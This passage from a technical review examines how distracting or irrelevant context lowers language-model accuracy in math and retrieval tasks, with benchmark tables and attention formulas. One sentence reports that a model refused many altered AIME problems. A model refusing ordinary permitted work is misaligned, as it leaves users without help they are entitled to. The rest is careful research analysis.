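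The same program generated the training and test problems from the same sentence patterns, so the model may have learned to recognize distractors only in this format. The result shows that a small model can learn to ignore irrelevant statements, but not that the skill would carry over to a page from a search engine.

### A possible mechanism

Niu, Yuan and colleagues looked for the source of distraction in the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), they put a short context before an unfinished sentence, such as "Greece is located on the continent of", and compared the probabilities with and without the context. The wrong continuation "Asia" became more probable after the context "Japan is in Asia", and also after the single word "Asia". Words picked at random also became more probable when they appeared in the context. For example, the context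 "Promotion" made "Promotion" a more probable answer to a question about fruit.

They call this contextual entrainment. It appeared in all five models they tested, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. The probability of the repeated token typically started between 0.001% and 0.1% and rose by a factor of 10 to 100. The effect occurs whatever the context means, but its size varies with meaning, since false statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

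A hundredfold rise from 0.01% still leaves a token at 1%, so entrainment alone will rarely change an answer to which the model assigns a high probability. In the test on capital cities, the correct capital's score before the softmax was on average 10.76 higher than the distracting capital's without a context, and 7.69 higher with a distracting context. Raising $e$ to these differences shows that the correct capital went from about 47,000 times as probable as the distracting one to about 2,200 times, and it remained the top choice. For the color of the inside of a fruit, the lead with a distracting context was only 0.97, which makes the right color 2.6 times as probable as the wrong one. In such cases, a small increase in the probability of a word from the context can decide the answer.

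Irrelevant text can also help. Without context, Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When the prompt was preceded by a sentence stating that the primary language of Russia is Russian, the model shifted to "Spanish". The added sentence does not contain the answer, but it shows what kind of answer is needed. Niu and colleagues therefore object to grouping all text that lacks the answer into a single harmful category.

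They traced the effect to particular attention heads, the separate attention computations that run in parallel within each layer. For capital cities, 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were responsible. When they set the output of these heads to zero, the average rank of the distracting capital among all possible tokens fell from about 38th to 1,290th, not far from its rank of 1,757th without any context. This did little harm to the model's other abilities. But each kind of fact involved a different set of 30 to 110 heads, so switching off a single set would not remove the effect for every kind of fact.

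Entrainment fits the error about Lucy's balance, in which the model copied the $10 rent into its calculation. It fits the Jessica problem less well, because the program there wrongly subtracted a number that belonged in the problem. Entrainment also doesn't explain by itself why on-topic sentences did so much more harm, since it makes any repeated token more probable. Niu and colleagues tested one-word answers to factual questions, not arithmetic, so the link to the 2023 experiment is a conjecture.

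### Thinking models

GSM-IC is no longer a hard test for strong models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, on its most difficult versions, in which the added sentence is on topic, uses a name that overlaps with one in the problem, and contains a number of similar size. Accuracy was high and hardly changed with the amount of reasoning.

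Gema and colleagues then built an easier question with a more tempting distractor. In one example, a person has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. The model has to say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In its written reasoning, it often reached the simple answer and then returned to the probabilities. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable.

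DeepSeek-R1 seemed to do much worse. When it answered each question five times with five distractors present, its accuracy was 70% for the shortest responses and 30% for the longest. This does not prove that long reasoning causes errors, since a model that has already gone wrong may write more. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, R1's accuracy did not fall this way, but Claude Opus 4's still did.

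The closest 2026 successor to GSM-IC, *DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026), is in Bangla. It added an average of 2.7 distractors to each of 1,250 school problems, in three variants. Some distractors gave quantities for other people or places, some gave irrelevant properties of the same objects, and some described events that did not happen or were later reversed. On the larger of two problem sets, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 66.9% for Qwen3-8B, a thinking model, from 72.3% to 48.7% for Gemma 3 12B, which has no thinking mode, and from 53.7% to 13.0% for the small Qwen2.5-3B. The three models kept 82%, 67% and 24% of their original accuracy, respectively.

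Thinking therefore seems to help, but the distractors nearly doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses, from about 1,800 tokens to 3,500. For the models without thinking, quantities that belonged to someone else did the most harm, much as overlapping names and topics did in 2023.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) used harder problems and longer irrelevant texts. They gave thinking models a random document, a random chat history or a hard distractor that another model had written for the question. The table shows accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

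| Model and test | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
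| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 66.7 | 39.9 | 59.6 | 60.7 |

Every distractor lowered every score. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a six-point loss is about two problems, but the GPQA losses are based on more questions. Random text often lowered scores as much as hard distractors did, unlike in 2023. A document or a chat is also much longer than a sentence, so length may explain part of the loss. DeepSeek-R1 lost 35 points on AIME, far more than the 5 it lost on GPQA, so the AIME test needs repeating.

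Lee and colleagues report a drop of up to 80% across their tests, which also cover retrieval, tool use and other tasks. The 80% drop is for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and is calculated using the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. The model's ordinary average over the same 11 tests falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%.

Some newer models have done better on a more unusual test. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) alters AIME problems in 13 ways, three of which interleave a second problem with the first by line, word or character. For these three, the prompt explains the scheme and tells the model to solve only the first problem. Across all 13 alterations, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy, Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts, and open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Most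 of the alterations scramble the text instead of adding to it, so these averages are weak evidence about the effect of irrelevant content on its own.

A second experiment by Golikov and colleagues did isolate it. They asked models to solve several unrelated, unaltered problems in a row and scored only the last one. The model's own work on the earlier problems served as the irrelevant text, and it made all five open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, less accurate on the last problem. The commercial models held up better.

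## How a small share of misleading passages lowers accuracy

Shi and colleagues added only one irrelevant sentence to each problem, but a retriever that fetches hundreds of passages can return many hard distractors. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied the share of hard distractors in long prompts while keeping the length fixed. Accuracy usually fell steeply as that share rose from zero to a tenth, and much more slowly after that.

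### The same length with a different mixture

Each prompt contained the answer passage and enough distractors of 100 to 150 tokens each to reach a set length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had ranked highly for the question. A language model discarded any that contained the answer in any wording. The other distractors were either a repeated filler text ("The grass is green. The sky is blue...") or random Wikipedia passages. Gao and colleagues shuffled all the passages to avoid favoring any position.

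The experiments used 200 questions per setting from NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The table shows accuracy on NaturalQuestions at 128,000 tokens, with filler making up the rest of the prompt.

| Share of hard distractors | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 23.0 |
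| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 41.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 77.5 |

With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of two to four points, so small reversals mean little. To measure how early the loss comes, Gao and colleagues define a drop ratio. If $A(p)$ is the accuracy when a share $p$ of the distractors are hard, the ratio is

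$$\frac{A(0\%)-A(10\%)}{A(0\%)-A(100\%)}$$

An even decline would give 0.1, because the first tenth of the hard distractors would cause a tenth of the loss. The accuracy tables give these ratios for the 128,000-token prompts with filler:

| Model | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
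| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

The paper's text attributes the 0.58 on NaturalQuestions to Qwen2.5-7B, but according to its own tables this is the figure for Llama-3.1-8B.

Qwen3-Next-80B, the strongest model, is a partial exception because its accuracy declined more gradually. On PopQA it lost 4 points as the share of hard distractors rose from zero to a tenth, and another 6.5 as it rose to two tenths. Short prompts are another exception. At 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0% on NaturalQuestions with no hard distractors, 89.5% when a tenth of the distractors were hard and 82.5% when all of them were.

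The filler makes the start of the curve steeper. When every distractor repeats the same few sentences about grass and sky, the answer passage is the only real article text in the prompt, so the model does not have to choose between passages. Random Wikipedia passages are a fairer starting point. With these and no hard distractors, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 44.5% on NaturalQuestions. It lost 12 points as the share of hard distractors rose from zero to a tenth, and another half a point as the share rose further. Llama-3.1-8B lost 16.5 of its 20 points over the same first tenth, so the curve starts steeply even without the filler.

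For some combinations the ratio is meaningless. On HotpotQA with random passages, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 43.5%, then rose to 48.0%. The ratio is 5.5 only because the total change was one percentage point.

### Share or number

At about 125 tokens per passage, a 128,000-token prompt holds roughly 1,000 passages, so 10% means 100 hard distractors and 1% means ten. A 4,000-token prompt holds only about 30 passages, so 10% means three hard distractors. This probably explains why the first 10% did no harm in Llama-3.1-8B's short prompts.

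The published scores allow a rough comparison between the effects of the share and the number of hard distractors. A 4,000-token prompt with only hard distractors and a 128,000-token prompt in which 3% of the distractors are hard both contain about 30 hard distractors. Averaged over the four question sets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82% on the short prompts and 78% on the long ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B scored 90% and 88%. For these two models, about 30 hard distractors did similar harm whether they made up all of the distractors or 3% of them. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 75% to 51%, so the length or the filler also lowered its accuracy.

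### Why the first few take most of the attention

Gao and colleagues explain the steep start by the softmax, which divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens. Suppose the answer passage has $T_g$ tokens, the distractors have $T_d$ in total, and the question and instructions have $T_o$. Every token in the answer passage has the score $z$. Tokens in hard distractors score lower by a margin $\Delta_h$, those in weak distractors by a larger margin $\Delta_e$, and the remaining tokens by $\Delta_o$. If a share $p$ of the distractor text is hard, the answer passage's share of the attention is

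$$\alpha(p)=\frac{T_g e^{z}}{T_g e^{z}+(1-p)T_d e^{z-\Delta_e}+pT_d e^{z-\Delta_h}+T_o e^{z-\Delta_o}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $T_g e^{z}$ gives

$$\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1+(1-p)a+pb+c}$$

with

$$a=\frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_e},\qquad b=\frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_h},\qquad c=\frac{T_o}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_o}$$

The lemma in the paper leaves out $T_g$, which makes $a$, $b$ and $c$ too large by a factor of 100 or more. The curve still falls and flattens in the same way, because the formula has the same form for any positive values of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

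Call the denominator $D$. It grows in a straight line as $p$ increases, by $b-a$ over the whole range, and $b$ is larger than $a$ because hard distractors have the smaller margin. The slope of $\alpha$ and the rate at which the slope changes are

$$\alpha'=-\frac{b-a}{D^2},\qquad \alpha''=\frac{2(b-a)^2}{D^3}$$

The slope is always negative, so adding hard distractors always reduces attention to the answer passage. The second expression is always positive, so the curve is convex, which means each further distractor reduces that attention by less than the one before.

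Gao and colleagues illustrate this with 100 distractors and scores of 9 for the answer passage, 8 for a hard distractor and 1 for an easy one. Treating each passage as one token gives:

| Hard distractors out of 100 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on the answer passage | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

With ten hard distractors, for example, the denominator is the sum of 1 for the answer passage, $10e^{-1}=3.68$ for the hard distractors and $90e^{-8}=0.03$ for the easy ones. The answer passage's share is therefore $1/4.71$, or about 21%.

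If all 100 distractors are hard and a filter removes half of them, the weight rises only from 0.03 to 0.05. Removing 90 raises it to 0.21, and even with one hard distractor left, it is only about 0.7. These values are almost the same if easy passages replace the removed ones.

The formula also suggests why the loss may be more gradual for a stronger model. When the weak distractors and the other tokens receive almost no attention, the drop ratio for the attention weight is

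$$\frac{0.1\,(1+b)}{1+0.1\,b}$$

This is 0.81 for $b=37$, about the value in the example, but only 0.25 for $b=2$. A model that scores hard distractors well below the answer passage has a smaller $b$ and loses attention more evenly. Qwen3-Next-80B's low ratios would fit this pattern, but Gao and colleagues measured the margins in only two Llama models.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the margin was about 7 to 10 for filler and 2 to 3 for hard distractors, with an average difference of 5.83. A hard distractor token therefore received about $e^{5.83} \approx 340$ times the softmax weight of a filler token. If 10% of the distractors were hard, they would receive 97% of the attention that goes to distractors. The difference fell from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were, which makes the early part of the curve even steeper.

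### Does attention weight predict accuracy?

The derivation concerns attention, and Gao and colleagues did not test whether models were more likely to answer a question correctly when more of their attention was on the answer passage. For that link they cite work on retrieval heads, the small group of attention heads that pick out relevant information from a prompt. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) argues that some methods of compressing a prompt make models less factual because they disable these heads. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues used the attention of selected heads to choose which parts of a long text to keep. On two tasks that require combining several facts, performance was more than 10% better with the selected parts than with the full text, so the attention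 of these heads carries information about relevance.

*LongCrafter* (2026) found that models trained to locate evidence gave it more attention and answered more accurately than models trained on other data, but the training could have improved attention and accuracy separately. Lee and colleagues show that reasoning models direct a disproportionate share of attention to distractor tokens, but this evidence is also correlational.

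The measured margins suggest that attention and accuracy are only loosely related. If the margins stay at 2.5 for hard distractors and 8.5 for filler, and the distractors contain 1,000 times as many tokens as the answer passage, the formula predicts that the answer passage receives about 83% of the attention when no distractors are hard, 10% when a tenth are hard and 1% when all are. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on NaturalQuestions in these three cases was 87.0%, 72.5% and 62.0%. From the second case to the third, predicted attention falls by a factor of about nine, while accuracy falls by a seventh. The model evidently can answer correctly without most of a head's attention on the answer passage, and it may know some answers from training.

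Gao and colleagues also tried sharpening attention by dividing every score by a temperature of 0.9 before the softmax, which widens all the margins by 11%. Accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They conclude that the model depends on the temperature used in its training. The test provides little evidence for or against the theory, because the change affects every head and is small where it should help. In the example with ten hard distractors, it would raise the weight on the answer passage only from 0.21 to 0.23.

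### The strongest of many distractors

The formula gives every hard distractor the same score. In practice, some will match the question better than others, and a larger set is more likely to include one that scores higher than the answer passage. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) model this variation in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They assume that the scores of $N$ distractors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the answer's score is at most $\gamma$.

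Suppose the model needs at least half of the attention on the answer, and otherwise has accuracy $a_0$ at best. One distractor with a score above $\gamma$ is then enough to take away that half. The chance that all $N$ stay below $\gamma$ is $\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)^N$, where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed

$$a_0+(1-a_0)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)^{N}$$

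If the answer's score is three standard deviations above the average distractor's and $a_0$ is zero, the limit is 97% for 20 distractors, 87% for 100 and 26% for 1,000. To keep the limit from falling, $\gamma$ has to grow roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is 3.0 standard deviations for 100 distractors and 3.7 for 1,000.

This is a minimum requirement, because it considers only the strongest distractor. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, add up the effect of all close competitors. If $m$ distractor tokens score within $\Delta$ of a single answer token, the answer's weight is at most

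$$\frac{1}{1+m\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

For a token to keep at least half of the attention when $m$ other tokens all score lower by the same margin, that margin must be at least $\ln m$, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000. The required margin grows slowly, though faster than $\sqrt{\ln N}$.

Bansal and colleagues also argue that thinking cannot fully compensate for lost attention, because a token generated during thinking can carry information from the evidence only to the extent that it attends to the evidence. When Qwen3-4B had to find a bug in code or an error in a list of bank transactions, thinking helped if the text was short, but the benefit almost disappeared when it was long. However, if even one thinking token does retrieve the evidence, later tokens can use that token's copy of it.

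Ghaffari and colleagues ran only small tests on commercial models. GPT-4o had to retrieve a fact from a passage of a novel that also contained decoys, sentences with the same wording but different values. It was right in 10 of 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in 8 of 10 trials each with 300, 500 and 1,000. All of its wrong answers came from decoys. Two errors in ten could easily be chance, and accuracy did not fall further beyond 300 sentences.

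In a more informative test, the researchers kept the prompt at 300 records and about 20,000 tokens and changed only the kind of distractor. One question asked for the castle of Stannis Baratheon, a character in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The distractors were notes about unrelated objects, other facts from the same fictional world, records of other characters' castles in the same format, or records in that format for other characters named Baratheon.

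| Distractors | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 100 | 100 |
| Same fictional world, different kind of fact | 100 | 100 |
| Same format, different character | 88.9 | 96.7 |
| Same format, shared surname | 100 | 98.3 |

Distractors in an identical format lowered accuracy here, while those that were merely on topic did not. Only Claude Sonnet 4's drop is statistically clear, but it amounts to 4 errors in 36 answers, and a third of all calls to the model failed. Oddly, distractors with a shared surname did less harm than those with unrelated names, though a larger test might not repeat this. GPT-4.1 always cited the right record, even when its answer was wrong, so its errors came after it had found the evidence.

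Ghaffari and colleagues report a much steeper drop for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The model had to find a secret code among 50 other sentences, some of which differed from the true one only in the number. Accuracy fell from 100% without such decoys to 67% with one, 33% with two and 7% with five. The question gave the model no way to tell which code was right, and guessing among the candidates would give 50%, 33% and 17%. The results are close to these rates given only 15 trials per point, so they are not evidence about attention, even though the curve resembles the one in *The First Drop of Ink*.

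### Removing passages

A filter that removes hard distractors also shortens the prompt, and either change could raise accuracy. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One filter started from a prompt with 80% hard distractors and removed only those. The other started with 20% and removed only random passages. At each step the two prompts had the same length, but they contained different amounts of hard text:

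| Prompt length (tokens) | Hard text left when removing hard distractors | Hard text left when removing random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 105,000 | 26,000 |
| 89,000 | 63,000 | 26,000 |
| 47,000 | 21,000 | 26,000 |
| 27,000 | 1,000 | 26,000 |

Both filters raised accuracy by nearly the same amount as they shortened the prompt to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors gave better results only in the last step, when almost no hard text was left. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from ordinary filtering comes from the shorter prompt.

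The result is also a problem for the researchers' attention formula. Under that formula, cutting the hard text from 105,000 tokens to 21,000 should raise the weight on the answer passage about fivefold, while removing random passages should barely change it if they compete as weakly as filler. But accuracy rose equally in both cases. Random Wikipedia passages may compete more strongly than filler, the only weak distractor whose margin the researchers measured. If they don't, something other than this attention weight must account for much of the gain.

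In another experiment, Gao and colleagues shortened the prompt from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose similarly in all three cases. They describe this as the pure effect of length, but the number of hard distractors also fell by almost 80%, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Results from prompts with only filler suggest that the effect of length differs greatly between models. Lengthening these prompts from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered accuracy on NaturalQuestions by 2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

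Ghaffari and colleagues tested a filter that a developer could use in practice. They gave GPT-4.1 questions from HotpotQA with either up to 512,000 tokens of passages or only the 16 passages that a keyword search ranked highest. Without the filter, exact-match accuracy was 65% at 32,000 tokens and 57% at 512,000. At the longest length, the filter kept both necessary passages for 79% of the questions, and on those questions it raised accuracy from 59.5% to 70.9%. The gain over all questions was only 2 points, because the filter discarded at least one necessary passage for the other 21%.

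Keeping 192 passages instead of 16 preserved the evidence for 93% of the questions and raised overall accuracy to 64%. This was 7 points higher than with the unfiltered prompt, with a confidence interval of 0 to 14 points on 100 questions. The keyword filter keeps the passages that most resemble the question, so it probably removed mostly unrelated text and left many of the hard distractors. It may have helped for the same reason that removing random passages did in the other experiment.

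### Whether random passages can help

If removing random passages raises accuracy, adding them should lower it. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, reported that it could do the opposite. They gave several small models the answer passage together with either related passages that lacked the answer or random ones. With the answer passage next to the question, Llama-2 7B scored:

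| Added passages | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 56.4 | 42.8 | 39.7 | 38.0 | 37.2 | 41.2 | 37.8 |
| Random | 56.4 | 48.6 | 50.3 | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 | 55.9 |

Adding one related passage lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, and adding 17 more lowered it by another 5. Gao and colleagues later found the same steep initial drop in longer prompts. Random passages also lowered accuracy at first, but with 14 of them the model scored slightly higher than with none. When the answer passage was far from the question, random passages lowered Llama-2's accuracy at every number tested. Another model, Falcon, never benefited from them in this test.

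The gain of "up to 35%" that Cuconasu and colleagues report comes from a test with an ordinary retriever. Adding 15 random passages to four retrieved ones raised Llama-2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35% but only 6.6 percentage points. They suggested that attention can become too concentrated and that random text spreads it out. Consistent with this, the entropy of the attention scores, a measure of how widely attention is spread, roughly tripled when they added random passages to the answer passage. They did not consider the question settled.

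Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced these results in *The Powerless Noise* and traced the benefit mainly to the prompt. The original instruction asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no passage contained one, and the program cut off every response after 15 tokens. Many responses counted as wrong because they were cut off or the model refused to answer. These failures were often more common when the prompt contained only the answer passage. Llama-3 8B, for example, mostly produced underscores and repeated the length limit.

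The researchers then used each model's normal chat format, dropped the length instruction and the "NO-RES" option, and allowed up to 100 tokens. The table shows accuracy with the answer passage alone and with 14 random passages before it.

| Model | Original prompt, alone | Original prompt, 14 random | Revised prompt, alone | Revised prompt, 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
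| Llama-3 8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised prompt, adding random passages lowered every model's accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a differently worded prompt, random passages still raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 2 points, but the model was less accurate overall with that prompt. The original finding is therefore weak support for adding random text to a real system.

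Mazuryk and colleagues also reproduced the drop in accuracy from related passages, but only with the original prompt. Revising the prompt raised Llama-2's accuracy by 20 points when the model was given only the answer passage, so part of the 13.6-point loss from adding a single related passage may also come from how the model had to respond.

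## Position and distractors in working retrieval systems

In a working system, the retriever sets the order of the passages. Several of them may contain the answer, or none may, and the distractors are the other passages the retriever ranked highly.

### An early test with a real retriever

In their 2023 study, Liu and colleagues put the k passages that Contriever ranked highest for each NaturalQuestions query into the prompt, and measured retrieval recall and answer accuracy as k grew. Accuracy leveled off long before recall did. Going from 20 to 50 passages raised accuracy by only 1 to 1.5 points.

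*Lost in the Middle* concluded that the models made poor use of the extra passages, ranked 21 to 50. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer 56% of the questions with no passages, so it already knew some of the answers that the retriever found in those extra passages.

Liu and colleagues suggested moving relevant passages closer to the start of the prompt or retrieving fewer passages. Whether either helps depends on how misleading the other passages are and where they appear in the prompt.

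### The distracting effect of a passage

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to measure how misleading a passage is. They give a model a question and one passage that does not contain the answer, and tell it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not answer the question. The distracting effect of passage $p$ for question $q$ is the probability that the model fails to decline:

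$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

One test question asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a misleading passage stating that many people incorrectly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, 0.44 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. When Falcon-3-3B received the answer passage followed by this one, it answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It answered correctly when the second passage was instead about other Willie Nelson songs in films.

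Amiraz and colleagues call a passage a hard distractor if its score is above 0.8 and a weak one if it is below 0.2. For questions from NaturalQuestions, they paired the passage containing the answer with a hard or weak distractor and averaged accuracy over both orders of the two passages. A hard distractor lowered the accuracy of seven models by 6 to 11 points, and a weak one by 0.5 to 5 points. Even for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by 6 points.

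Of the four kinds of passage that Claude wrote, those that only discussed a related topic were the least distracting on average. The most distracting kind offered a wrong answer and described it as uncertain. The models tended to be misled by the same passages.

If a model ignores the instruction and answers from its parameters, a harmless passage gets a high score. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, where this error should affect all of them similarly. A fixed cutoff such as 0.8 does not correct for this error.

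### One answer passage and one hard distractor

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues used this score to study passage position in controlled prompts and real search results. In the controlled tests, they gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 questions each from NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and PopQA, with five passages per question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the answers. The table shows accuracy by the position of the answer passage when the other passages were weak distractors.

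| Hard distractor | Answer 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Without a hard distractor, the position gap is 3.7 points, which is small but probably real. With 1,500 questions, chance would produce a gap of more than about 3 points only one time in 20, even if a fifth of the answers changed between positions.

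A single hard distractor lowered accuracy more than putting the answer passage in the worst position did. The average drop was 6.1 points with the distractor in third place and 7.4 points with it in fifth, which is next to the question and was also the best place for the answer passage. When Cuconasu and colleagues moved the hard distractor through all the positions, its distracting effect was 36% to 44% at the ends of the list and 28% to 34% in the middle. The positions that help the model use an answer passage therefore also make a misleading passage more harmful.

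In one example, Qwen was asked when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The expected answer is 2002, the year of the Winter Games in Salt Lake City, and the second passage contains it. Another passage, about the Summer Games, mentions Atlanta in 1996. Qwen answered 1996 when that passage was fifth and 2002 when it was third.

### What better retrievers return

For the second part, the researchers used another 500 questions from each set and searched 27.5 million Wikipedia passages. They compared BM25, a keyword search, with BGE, a retriever that compares lists of numbers representing the meaning of text. They also ran each with a reranker, a slower model that rescores and reorders the first 25 results.

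The table shows how often the results included a hard distractor and how accurately Qwen2.5-7B answered. The accuracy figures are averages over five ways of ordering the passages.

| Retriever | Hard distractor in top 5 | Hard distractor in top 10 | Accuracy, 5 passages | Accuracy, 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37.1 | 50.5 | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| BM25 with reranker | 49.3 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 60.1 |
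| BGE | 49.8 | 62.8 | 68.3 | 69.5 |
| BGE with reranker | 52.7 | 65.5 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

Better retrievers returned hard distractors more often, probably because the wrong passages they still return are those that best seem to answer the question. Amiraz and colleagues found the same tendency within a single list, where wrong passages near the top were more distracting than those further down. After reranking, the wrong passages in the top five were even more distracting.

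The better retrievers still led to much higher accuracy, because the benefit of finding the answer more often far outweighed the harm from the extra distractors. With five passages, Qwen scored almost 20 points higher with BGE and the reranker than with plain BM25.

In the table by Cuconasu and colleagues, the share of questions with a hard distractor is above 60% only for the two BGE systems. That share includes questions the model still answered correctly, so it does not support their conclusion that retrievers return passages that reduce accuracy for more than 60% of the questions. In the controlled test, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points, so for most questions it did not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

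The count also depends on the fixed cutoff of 0.8, so it could include harmless passages for questions that Qwen can answer from its parameters. The differences between question sets suggest that such passages are not the main reason for the count. With BGE and the reranker, 76% of PopQA questions had a hard distractor in the top ten, compared with 45% of TriviaQA questions. But Qwen could answer only 20% of the PopQA questions from its parameters, compared with 69% for TriviaQA.

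### Five ways to order the passages

Cuconasu and colleagues then tested whether a better order would help. In their prompts, the question comes after the passages. They tried five orders:

- *Rank order* puts the retriever's best result first, furthest from the question.
- *Reversed order* puts the best result last, next to the question.
- *Random order* shuffles the passages.
- *Relevance order* puts the best results where the model made most use of an answer passage in the controlled test. For Qwen with five passages, the top result goes fifth, the next one first, and the rest fourth, third and second.
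- *Distraction order* puts the best results where a hard distractor did least harm. For Qwen, the top result goes third, and the others go second, fourth, first and fifth.

The table shows accuracy with passages from BGE and the reranker.

| Model | Passages | Rank | Reversed | Random | Relevance | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
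| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.4 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 64.5 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 70.1 | 68.8 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 74.3 |

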